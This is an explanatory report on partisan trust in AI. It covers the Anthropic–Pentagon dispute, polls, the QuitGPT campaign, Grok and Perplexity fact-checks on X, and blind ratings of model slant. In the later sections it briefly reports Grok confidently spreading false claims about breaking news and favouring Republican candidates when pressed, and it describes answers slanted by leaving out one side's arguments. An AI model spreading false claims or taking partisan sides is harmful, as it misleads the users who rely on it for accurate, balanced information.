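Democrats' distrust of AI companies is growing, and The Harris Poll attributes it largely to worries about job losses and the concentration of power in a few firms. Complaints about "woke AI" come mainly from the right and concern the answers AI gives ("woke" is a usually disparaging word for left-wing attitudes, especially on race and gender). A Republican can therefore think that ChatGPT's answers lean left and still admire OpenAI as a successful American business, while a Democrat who finds the same answers fair can think the company has too much power.

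The complaint also has roots in the 2010s, when, according to The Harris Poll, technology companies seemed sympathetic to progressive values and had better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans. In Pew's February survey, 53% of Republicans still had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. A politician who attacks "woke AI" therefore has a large audience on the right, even though Democrats now distrust the companies more.

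## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not over slanted answers, which a separate federal rule covers. But a president attacking a company by name is an unusually clear party cue, so the dispute is a good place to look for the effects of such cues.

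### From two limits to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

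In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

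On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Declaring Anthropic essential would be hard to reconcile with labeling it a security risk.

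Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Trump's post appeared the next day, about an hour before the deadline. It gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. As of September, no other American company had received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

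Hours after the announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. If so, the limits alone can't explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

Politicians and executives gave the public conflicting signals. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned whether politics was driving the decision. Elon Musk, who owns a competing assistant, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". But Sam Altman told CNBC, shortly before announcing OpenAI's deal, that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it cared about safety. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that former defence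 and intelligence officials from both parties asked Congress to investigate the designation.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures later that month and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's constitutional right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. President Biden appointed Lin (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

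A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the second case on 25 September. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Trump had appointed Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion. But a Republican president had also appointed the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, so the judges did not simply divide by party.

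Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and was still waiting for an answer in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also still pending in October. For now, the Pentagon can refuse to use Claude, while other federal agencies can buy it. Interim rulings had produced much the same division by May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

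The judges disagreed about whether a company's public stance is a reason to distrust its model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Judge Lin wrote that this left "trust" as the only objection specific to Anthropic, and found no good reason to believe that the company would sabotage its product. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the company disliked.

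Testing Claude could settle only part of this disagreement. Testers could check whether the current version carries out military tasks as instructed, but not whether Anthropic would change that behavior in the next version. Anyone who distrusts the company's intentions would also want control over updates or tests of every new version.

### Taking sides and agreeing on principles

Voters divided sharply by party over the dispute. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. The pollster told respondents that Anthropic limits military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thinks AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Independents favoured Anthropic by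 60% to 17%. Support for Anthropic was 64 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, and chance could account for only about five points of that gap.

Two weeks earlier, Republicans and Democrats had largely agreed that technology companies should limit how their products are used. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,976 adults that the polling firm Morning Consult conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February, two days before Trump's post. Among respondents, 67% of all adults and 65% of Republicans said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently.

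The table arranges questions from the two polls by the size of the partisan gap (Republicans minus Democrats).

| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF: a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| ITIF: companies have a responsibility to set limits | 73% | 65% | −8 |
| ITIF: companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance | 58% | 43% | −15 |
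| ITIF: penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| ITIF: oppose using emergency laws to force companies to comply | 57% | 29% | −28 |
| Change Research: side with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% | −64 |

Some of the partisan disagreement existed before anyone had to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth. In ITIF's poll, the gap grew from 8 to 28 points as the questions moved from a broad principle to forcing companies to comply. Many Republicans apparently support corporate limits in principle, but not when they interfere with something the military wants. Naming Anthropic had little effect by itself, as the gap on penalising the company was only 18 points.

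Much of the remaining increase probably occurred because Trump had attacked the company and the new question named a member of his cabinet. Compared with the share who had called the penalties overreach, support for Anthropic was 21 points higher among Democrats and 25 points lower among Republicans. Party cues would have this effect if Republicans followed Trump and Democrats reacted against him. But the polls also differed in wording and respondents, so the size of the cues' effect is unknown.

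Change Research also asked the same voters a general question, without naming Anthropic or Hegseth, about what should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent said the company should decide, and 23% wanted a compromise. Only 17% took a position close to Hegseth's, that the military should be able to use any important American technology whether the company agrees or not. But when the pollster described the dispute, 31% sided with Hegseth.

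The published totals imply that about 40% of the sample was Republican. Even if all of the 17% of respondents who gave the pro-military answer were Republicans, they would make up only about 43% of Republicans (17 ÷ 0.40). Since 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth, at least about 19% of Republicans must have supported him without choosing the general position closest to his. Either the names or the details in the dispute moved these voters, but the poll can't show which.

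People who agree on a principle can divide when a question names the two sides of a dispute, because the names give them more to consider. A Republican who thinks companies should set limits can answer the general question by thinking about companies. Asked to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, the same person can also consider which side the president is on, whether Hegseth is competent and whether Anthropic is honest. For someone who has heard almost nothing about the dispute, party may be the only useful information in the question. In ITIF's survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot. Chong and Mullinix found that party cues are strongest on unfamiliar issues.

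Some voters may also have misunderstood the facts. One Trump voter told Change Research that Anthropic had accepted $200 million and could not "say afterwards" how the government used its technology. The two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for military customers all along, and the Pentagon had asked to remove them. Telling voters this first might narrow the gap, since Tappin and Mckay found that policy information weakens party cues. A pollster could test the effect of names separately by randomly assigning respondents to read about either "Anthropic" and "Secretary Hegseth" or "an AI company" and "the military", with all other details the same.

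The limits themselves remained popular after Trump's attack. Morning Consult (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation from 6 to 8 March and found that 66% wanted the military to have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while 18% did not. Support could still have differed by party, since these figures cover all respondents.

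Siding with Anthropic is also different from trusting it. In Pew's February survey, 65% of Democrats had little or no confidence in AI companies, so many of those who backed Anthropic in March must distrust the industry and simply have preferred this company to Hegseth. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, the top choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, with 22%, while only 14% chose AI companies and 14% the military.

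### Downloads and the QuitGPT campaign

Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, the day after Trump's post. Some social media users were calling on people to abandon ChatGPT because of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Axios reported that the QuitGPT campaign's Instagram account had gained about 10,000 followers, according to its operator, and that a Reddit post urging people to "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" had received 30,000 upvotes. Critics also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a fund supporting Trump.

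Followers and upvotes are poor measures of how many people left ChatGPT, because someone can upvote a post and keep the app. Uninstalls are also an imperfect measure, since people who delete the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser. Even an accurate count of uninstalls would need to be compared with the count for an ordinary week, because people delete popular apps every day.

The download chart also exaggerates the change, because it ranks apps by new downloads and most people who want ChatGPT already have it. Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. If 1% of adults had switched from ChatGPT to Claude, Claude would have gained a sixth more users, while ChatGPT would have lost only one user in 44. A shift of that size could easily put Claude at the top of the chart with little effect on ChatGPT. Claude was also already growing quickly among businesses, so some of its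 downloads were unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

App stores don't publish their customers' party affiliation, and the new users may not have been mostly Democrats, since a week of headlines makes people of all parties curious about a product they had never heard of. Even if most were Democrats, the reason could be something other than party. For instance, the news might have appealed mainly to graduates, who are more likely to be Democrats. To find out, a pollster would have to know which assistants the same people used before and after the dispute, as well as their party and education.

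### The tools campaign staff choose

The most direct evidence that the parties use different assistants comes from a survey of 68 campaign professionals, published before the 2026 midterms and described in *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, an issue of Anchor Change's newsletter on technology and politics. Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and almost all Grok users were Republicans.

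The sample is very small. The percentages that Anchor Change reports for other questions fit a group of 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans. For example, 32% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans had a formal policy on how staff may use AI, which would be nine people and three. With groups this small, each person moves a party's figure by more than three points, and a difference between the parties has to reach about 26 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

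Campaign staff may also choose a tool for reasons other than trust, such as using what their consultants use or avoiding a company their candidate has criticised. The parties also use AI for different work. Among the Republicans, 61% used it to make images, video or audio, compared with 25% of the Democrats. Claude is mainly a tool for text and code, so this difference alone could lead more Republicans to ChatGPT. Without an earlier survey of the same kind, nobody can tell whether the split began with the Pentagon dispute.

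Campaign staff are still worth watching, because the public could later follow them, as it has followed activists on other issues.

### How far the effect spread

The dispute clearly affected which side people took, but there is much less evidence that it changed how much they trust Claude. The Axios Harris poll, published in May, found a one-point partisan gap for Anthropic. This is weak evidence either way, because the poll stopped collecting ratings only four days after Trump's post.

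YouGov's survey on whether AI gives accurate information began on 31 March, more than a month after the attack, and found a partisan gap of only three points. So the dispute did not create a large partisan divide over AI's answers in general. But so few people use Claude that their experience of it could hardly have created one. Even if every Claude user had stopped trusting AI, the national figure would have fallen by no more than about six points.

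Soon after calling Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon told the company that they were "very close" to a contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In August, officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Republicans who followed the story closely would have had reason to doubt that their leaders really considered Claude dangerous. But most people don't follow procurement disputes closely, and may remember only that Trump called the company "radical left".

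Harris collected most of its 2026 ratings before the attack, so they provide a useful baseline. If the 2027 poll uses the same questions and Anthropic's partisan gap has changed by more than about eight points, chance is unlikely to explain the change. If Democrats' ratings have risen relative to Republicans' for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, that would suggest the dispute was the cause. Similar shifts for both companies would suggest that opinion of the whole industry had changed.

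## Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on X

X users who ask Grok to fact-check posts lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found this pattern in *@Grok Is This True?*, which analysed 1,671,841 English-language requests made between February and September 2025. In a separate experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks only when they could see Grok's name. Polls about AI in general would miss this kind of divide.

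### How a fact-check works

Elon Musk controls both X, formerly Twitter, and Grok. Perplexity is a separate company whose assistant searches the web to answer questions. Both assistants have accounts on X that reply automatically when tagged. A user who doubts a post can reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and the assistant answers publicly in the same thread. That question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

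Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, which implies about 22 million interactions. Most of the fact-check requests concerned politics, economics and current events. The number of these requests depends on what qualifies as one, and a September 2026 revision of the study puts it at 1,555,275.

X doesn't ask users which party they support, so the researchers had to estimate it. Studies of social media usually do this from public information, such as which politicians and news outlets an account follows. Random errors in these estimates make the two parties look more alike than they are. The estimates also work best for people who show their politics online and are of little use for those who rarely engage with politics. English-language requests can come from outside the United States, so a Nigerian who follows American conservatives could be counted as a Republican.

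### Who asks which assistant

According to Rand's summary of the results, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. If X had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, Republicans would make up about 61% of the partisans asking Grok (1.59 ÷ 2.59), and Democrats would make up about 54% of those asking Perplexity (1.16 ÷ 2.16).

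The mix of parties on X can't explain why people asking Grok lean Republican while people asking Perplexity lean Democratic. If more Republicans than Democrats used X, both assistants would receive more Republican requests. The ratio of Republicans to Democrats was about 1.84 times as high among people asking Grok as among people asking Perplexity (1.59 × 1.16), and this comparison doesn't depend on the platform's mix of parties.

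Other composition effects are still possible. Grok is part of X, while users have to learn about Perplexity elsewhere. If graduates are more likely to have heard of Perplexity, its users would lean Democratic even if party did not influence their choice. People may also copy the accounts they follow. A Republican who sees other Republicans tagging Grok learns that it answers questions, and may never have compared it with another assistant.

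Asking an assistant a question also doesn't necessarily show trust in it. Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 for *Fact-check?* and had a language model classify them. The model labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the post's author, so they may already be sure of the answer.

Rand summarizes the result as "different political tribes, different AI referees". This fairly describes a tendency among people who request fact-checks on X, though many Democrats also ask Grok. It describes the general public much less well, since only 8% of American adults use Grok and few of them argue about politics on X. A single figure for the whole period also can't show whether the gap between the parties is growing.

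### Checking the picture against other records

Two other large collections of Grok conversations help show how people use it, but neither records users' party, so they can't confirm the Republican lean. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) contains about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations between March and October 2025.

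Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8% of requests in their random sample as attempts to verify something, compared with 7.6% in the study by Renault and colleagues. The two teams probably defined fact-checking differently, and the random sample covers all languages, with English making up just under half. Either way, most people who tag Grok want something other than a fact-check. The largest group, 36.6%, asked for general information.

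People use Grok to settle political arguments, but this isn't its main use. Migliarini and colleagues argue that users often treat Grok as an authoritative judge in polarising debates. The most frequent topics they report include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety, but they list only the ten largest of 1,112 topics, which may cover a small part of the conversations. In the random sample, 38.0% of exchanges touched on politics and 35.5% on entertainment, and only 12.5% of requests asked Grok to take part in a debate.

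Few people see a typical answer. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes. Migliarini and colleagues report an average of 38.8 likes, but a few very popular threads can produce a high average even if most replies get none. The person who asks is often among the few who read the answer, so a partisan lean among askers probably also appears among readers of the fact-checks.

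Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and concluded that many people try it but few use it heavily. That figure is probably too high, because a small random sample will usually include only one request from someone who made ten, making that person look like a one-time user. Frequent users may therefore account for a larger share of requests than the sample suggests. If those users are mostly Republicans, a count of requests would show a stronger Republican lean than a count of people.

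X users seem to have kept asking for fact-checks after Grok's first months. Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the requests that contained any of a few set phrases, such as "is this true", which puts the total at about 479,000 in two months, or 8,100 a day. Renault and colleagues counted about 6,900 requests a day in 2025 for Grok and Perplexity combined.

### Whose posts people question

Users from both parties were more likely to request fact-checks of Republicans' posts than of Democrats' posts. Rand puts the ratio at about two to one. Both assistants also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often.

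The fact that people question a post is poor evidence that it is false. Republicans' posts may reach more people on X, and accurate posts attract doubt too. When Grok gave a clear verdict in Wack and Warren's data, it rated 51.4% of the posts true.

The assistants' ratings are better evidence, and they agree with earlier research based on the judgments of professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. Grok's ratings are especially hard to dismiss as hostility to Republicans, because Musk has tried to make Grok less progressive than its competitors. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that Grok's answers have nonetheless converged with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

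A sceptical Republican could reply that the assistants all depend on the same sources. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has criticised. If those sources were biased against Republicans, Grok and Perplexity could repeat the same mistake, and their agreement would add little evidence that they were right. To settle this, researchers would have to test whether the assistants wrongly reject accurate posts by Republicans more often than those by Democrats.

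Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, even though it found fault with their own side more often, so they probably don't use it only because they prefer flattering verdicts. Grok's convenience and its association with Musk are more plausible reasons, although the usage data can't separate the two.

### How often the verdicts match

Grok and Perplexity gave matching verdicts on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining 33.8%, they disagreed more mildly, for example when one assistant gave a mixed verdict.

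Counting only clear verdicts better shows how often the two assistants contradict each other. Both gave a clear true or false verdict on at most 66.2% of the posts (52.6 + 13.6), since some matching verdicts may have been mixed. When both did, they contradicted each other at least 20.5% of the time (13.6 ÷ 66.2). Wack and Warren got a similar result in 2026, when they had a Perplexity model assess posts that Grok had rated true or false. The model disagreed with Grok in about 18% of the cases where it reached a conclusion. A Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity about the same post will usually get compatible answers, but they will quite often get conflicting ones.

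Because two assistants can agree and both be wrong, Renault and colleagues asked professional fact-checkers to rate 100 of the posts. They also tested Grok-4 through its API, which software developers use to send questions directly to the model. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren describe, used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. The margins of error in the table are approximate and treat each post as a single observation.

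| Comparison | Posts | Agreement | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X and fact-checkers | 100 | 54.5% | ±10 points |
| Perplexity on X and fact-checkers | 100 | 57.7% | ±10 points |
| Grok-4 through the API and fact-checkers | 100 | 64% | ±10 points |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 100 | 64.0% | ±10 points |
| Later version: Grok-3 and fact-checkers | 188 | 57.9% | ±7 points |
| Later version: fact-checkers with each other | 188 | 59.3% | ±7 points |

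Agreement between professionals is the right standard for judging the assistants, because no assistant can match two experts who disagree about a post. Many viral posts mix fact with opinion or leave out context, so experts can agree on the facts and still choose different labels. Some agreement also happens by chance. With three equally common verdicts, two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time.

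A sample of 100 posts is too small to measure accuracy precisely. The standard error for Grok's 54.5% is √(0.545 × 0.455 ÷ 100), or about 5 points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of roughly 44.5% to 64.5%, which just includes the 64.0% agreement between fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues still report that both assistants did significantly worse than the professionals, which is possible because everyone rated the same posts. A difficult batch lowers every figure, so the difference between two figures can be more precise than either figure alone.

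The sample is too small to show whether Perplexity is more accurate than Grok, because their accuracy differs by only 3.2 points. It is also too small to show whether either assistant treats the parties unequally. If half the posts came from each party, the difference in Grok's accuracy between Republicans' and Democrats' posts would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Reducing the margin of error for Grok's overall accuracy to 3 points would take about 1,100 posts.

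In the later version, Grok-3 was only 1.4 points behind the professionals, compared with 9.5 points for Grok on X in the earlier sample. The gap narrowed partly because the professionals agreed with each other less. The posts also differed, and a model that researchers test may perform differently from the account that replies on X. Researchers who question a model months after a post appeared may also give it an advantage, because it can find articles written after the user asked. This could also explain some of Grok-4's score through the API.

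Other comparisons suggest more caution. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, notes that in the first version of the study, the assistants rated as true 21% to 28% of posts that Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had found misleading. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a much larger test that compared 15 models with the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact on more than 6,000 claims. The larger sample removes most of the effect of chance, but it gives someone who distrusts PolitiFact no more reason to accept the result.

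Average accuracy also doesn't show when errors happen. Mantzarlis reports that Grok confidently spread false information about the Bondi Beach attack and the American strikes on Iran, though its assessments may be right more often than wrong overall. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the fighting. During breaking news, users most want a quick answer and reliable sources are hardest to find. An assistant can therefore do well on a random sample of posts and still fail when the most people are asking.

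These results may not apply to current versions of Grok. *@Grok Is This True?* covers replies from 2025, and the model has changed several times since. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers on abortion shifted between Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that in October researchers pressed Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, and it chose the Republican in 92% of its answers. Choosing candidates is very different from checking facts, and the consumer app refused to answer the same question. But Democrats who hear about such a result may trust Grok's fact-checks less, whether or not the fact-checks have changed.

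### Showing or hiding Grok's name

Usage data can't show whether people believe what they read, so Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 American participants. They preregistered their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose the most striking analysis afterwards. They showed participants fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity, with or without the assistant's name, and measured how the fact-checks affected the accuracy of participants' beliefs.

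The fact-checks moved participants' beliefs towards the verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly when they didn't know which assistant had written a fact-check, but their responses split by party when they saw that it came from Grok. Naming Perplexity produced no such split.

The parties split only when Grok's name appeared, which differences in education or age can't easily explain. That makes the split much stronger evidence of a partisan reaction than the usage data. Dislike of AI can't explain it either, since participants of both parties accepted Perplexity's fact-checks to a similar degree. The name "Grok" apparently works as a party cue, probably because people associate it with Musk. Trust in Grok also differed sharply by party. Republicans presumably trust it more, since they use it more.

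Perplexity's results suggest that people who use an assistant more don't necessarily trust it more. Its users on X leaned Democratic, but its name didn't make Democrats respond more strongly than Republicans. Some Democrats may ask Perplexity to avoid Grok, or because they happen to have heard of it, rather than because they especially trust it. Perplexity may also be too little known to have a political reputation.

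Finding a partisan split for Grok but none for Perplexity doesn't prove that the two differ, because the study could have missed a small split for Perplexity. If the participants were divided equally into four groups (each assistant, with and without its name), and each group had as many Republicans as Democrats, there would be only 199 people from each party per group (1,592 ÷ 8). That is enough to detect a large difference between the parties, but a small one could easily go undetected.

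The size of the partisan gap in Grok's effect matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fact-check from Grok makes Republicans' beliefs 12 points more accurate and Democrats' beliefs 8 points more accurate. Both parties would be better informed, and the main effect of Grok's name would be that Democrats learned a little less. If the figures were 20 and 0, the average effect would be the same, but Democrats' beliefs would not become more accurate, and Republicans and Democrats who started with the same false belief would end up further apart.

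X users have to type an assistant's name to get an answer, so the name is always visible. The experiment's named fact-checks are therefore closer to what people see there. The unnamed ones show that many people will accept an AI-written correction when nothing about its source suggests a political side. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement...*, found that AI fact-checks did more than traditional methods to make Republican users less likely to share false information from other Republicans.

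Hiding the assistant's name might help a fact-check persuade supporters of both parties, but it would also remove useful information. Someone who knows that Grok has made serious mistakes about wars has good reason to doubt its answer about a missile strike, whichever party they support. Publishing each assistant's error rate by topic would help readers judge its answers better than knowing its owner's politics would, provided they trusted whoever measured the errors.

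## Blind ratings of the political slant of AI answers

When Americans rate political answers without knowing which AI assistant wrote them, Republicans and Democrats mostly agree that the answers lean left. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found this in 2025, after collecting 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people on answers from 24 models. Because the names were hidden, people could react only to the answers, whereas in ordinary use they also react to the company behind an answer.

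### How votes become a slant score

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes how the researchers put the same political questions to every model, showed the answers to a sample of Americans and averaged their ratings. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the researchers used 30 questions and tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The topics included gun control, tariffs, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. None of the questions hinted at the answer the user wanted.

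Respondents compared two unlabelled answers at a time. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said which was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. Each person made 18 judgements (180,126 judgements ÷ 10,007 respondents).

The average of these votes measures perceived slant, or how far readers think a model's answers favour one side. A negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored −0.17. Suppose a vote for a Democratic slant counts as −1, a vote for a Republican slant as +1 and a vote for no slant as 0. A model would then score −0.17 if 45 of every 100 votes were for a Democratic slant, 28 for a Republican slant and 27 for no slant, or if 17 were for a Democratic slant and 83 for no slant.

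A score near zero is just as ambiguous. Readers might agree that the answers are even-handed, or half might call them left-wing and the other half right-wing. The second case would be a serious partisan divide that the overall score would not show, so the results for each party matter more here than the averages.

Showing people two answers at once makes omissions easier to notice, because one answer may contain an argument that the other left out. But each rating then depends partly on the other answer in the pair, so a moderate answer can look conservative beside a very liberal one. Pairing each model with many others should balance out this effect, but readers are still less likely to notice that an argument is missing if no model mentions it.

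One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The answer from Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured abolition on the grounds that the death penalty gives people no second chance and that ending it "promotes fairness". It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents rated this answer as quite left-leaning, one from Google's Gemini as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. Harrison describes a neutral answer from a Google model that gave strong arguments for both sides and pointed out that the states remain divided. Leaving out the other side's best arguments was enough for readers to see a slant in Qwen's answer, even without false statements.

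### Results by company and party

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw them this way. Republicans perceived a slant in answers from all eight companies' models and Democrats in answers from seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. The average scores for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were too close to zero to distinguish from neutral. Both Republicans and Democrats rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, even though Musk has campaigned against "woke" AI.

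A model's average score can hide differences between topics. Fox Business reports that respondents saw o3 as leaning left on 27 topics and as having no slant on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, but respondents saw it as leaning left on six topics, leaning right on three and having no slant on 21. "No slant" probably includes slants too small to detect. If every model and topic came up equally often, each model was in about 500 comparisons per topic (180,126 × 2 ÷ 24 ÷ 30), which gives a topic score a margin of error of up to 0.09.

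OpenAI responded that users can customise ChatGPT and that, under its published rules, the model should take an objective point of view on politics. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall replied that they had measured how users perceive the default answers, whatever the company intended.

The researchers repeated the test in late summer 2025 with the major models then available. All except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and this time Grok was the furthest left. In every model, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models compared, so the parties broadly but not completely agreed.

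### What hiding the names reveals

Around the time Republicans on X were turning to Grok for fact-checks, Republicans who did not know whose answers they were reading rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. So a conservative slant in Grok's answers probably does not explain why Republicans on X preferred it. The comparison is loose, because the two groups were different people and checking a fact is a different task from answering a question about the death penalty.

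Some of the partisan disagreement about named assistants may therefore come from the names. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall could not measure how much, because they never showed respondents the names. Renault and colleagues varied whether people saw Grok's name and found that the parties split only when people saw it. Reputation can also matter outside politics. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that users' ratings of a model reflect the expectations they were given at least as much as the model itself, even after they use it.

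The assistant's name can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same text when the assistant wasn't named. One likely reason is that people judge an answer relative to their own views, so a centrist answer looks further left to a conservative than to a liberal.

People can agree that an answer leans left and disagree about whether to trust it. A Democrat may notice that an answer about gun control favours her party's position and think the position is correct. A Republican who gives the answer the same rating may take the slant as a reason to stop using the assistant. If many people reacted this way, the parties could agree about slant and still differ in how much they trust AI assistants.

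So far, polls show little sign that perceived slant has made Republicans trust AI less than Democrats do. In YouGov's survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to trust AI to make unbiased decisions. Perhaps most people don't notice the slant in everyday use. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked respondents to look for bias and gave them a second answer for comparison, whereas people at home usually read one answer and often ask about things other than politics.

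### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Perceived left-wing slant fell significantly, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Republicans had seen more slant in the original answers, so a larger fall among them would bring the two parties' ratings closer together.

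Respondents also thought the neutral answers were better and were more likely to trust them. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future. This is only a stated intention, and such a small change may not visibly affect which assistant people use. But the result does suggest that some of the right's distrust of AI answers depends on their content, and that companies could reduce that distrust without changing their names or their leaders' politics.

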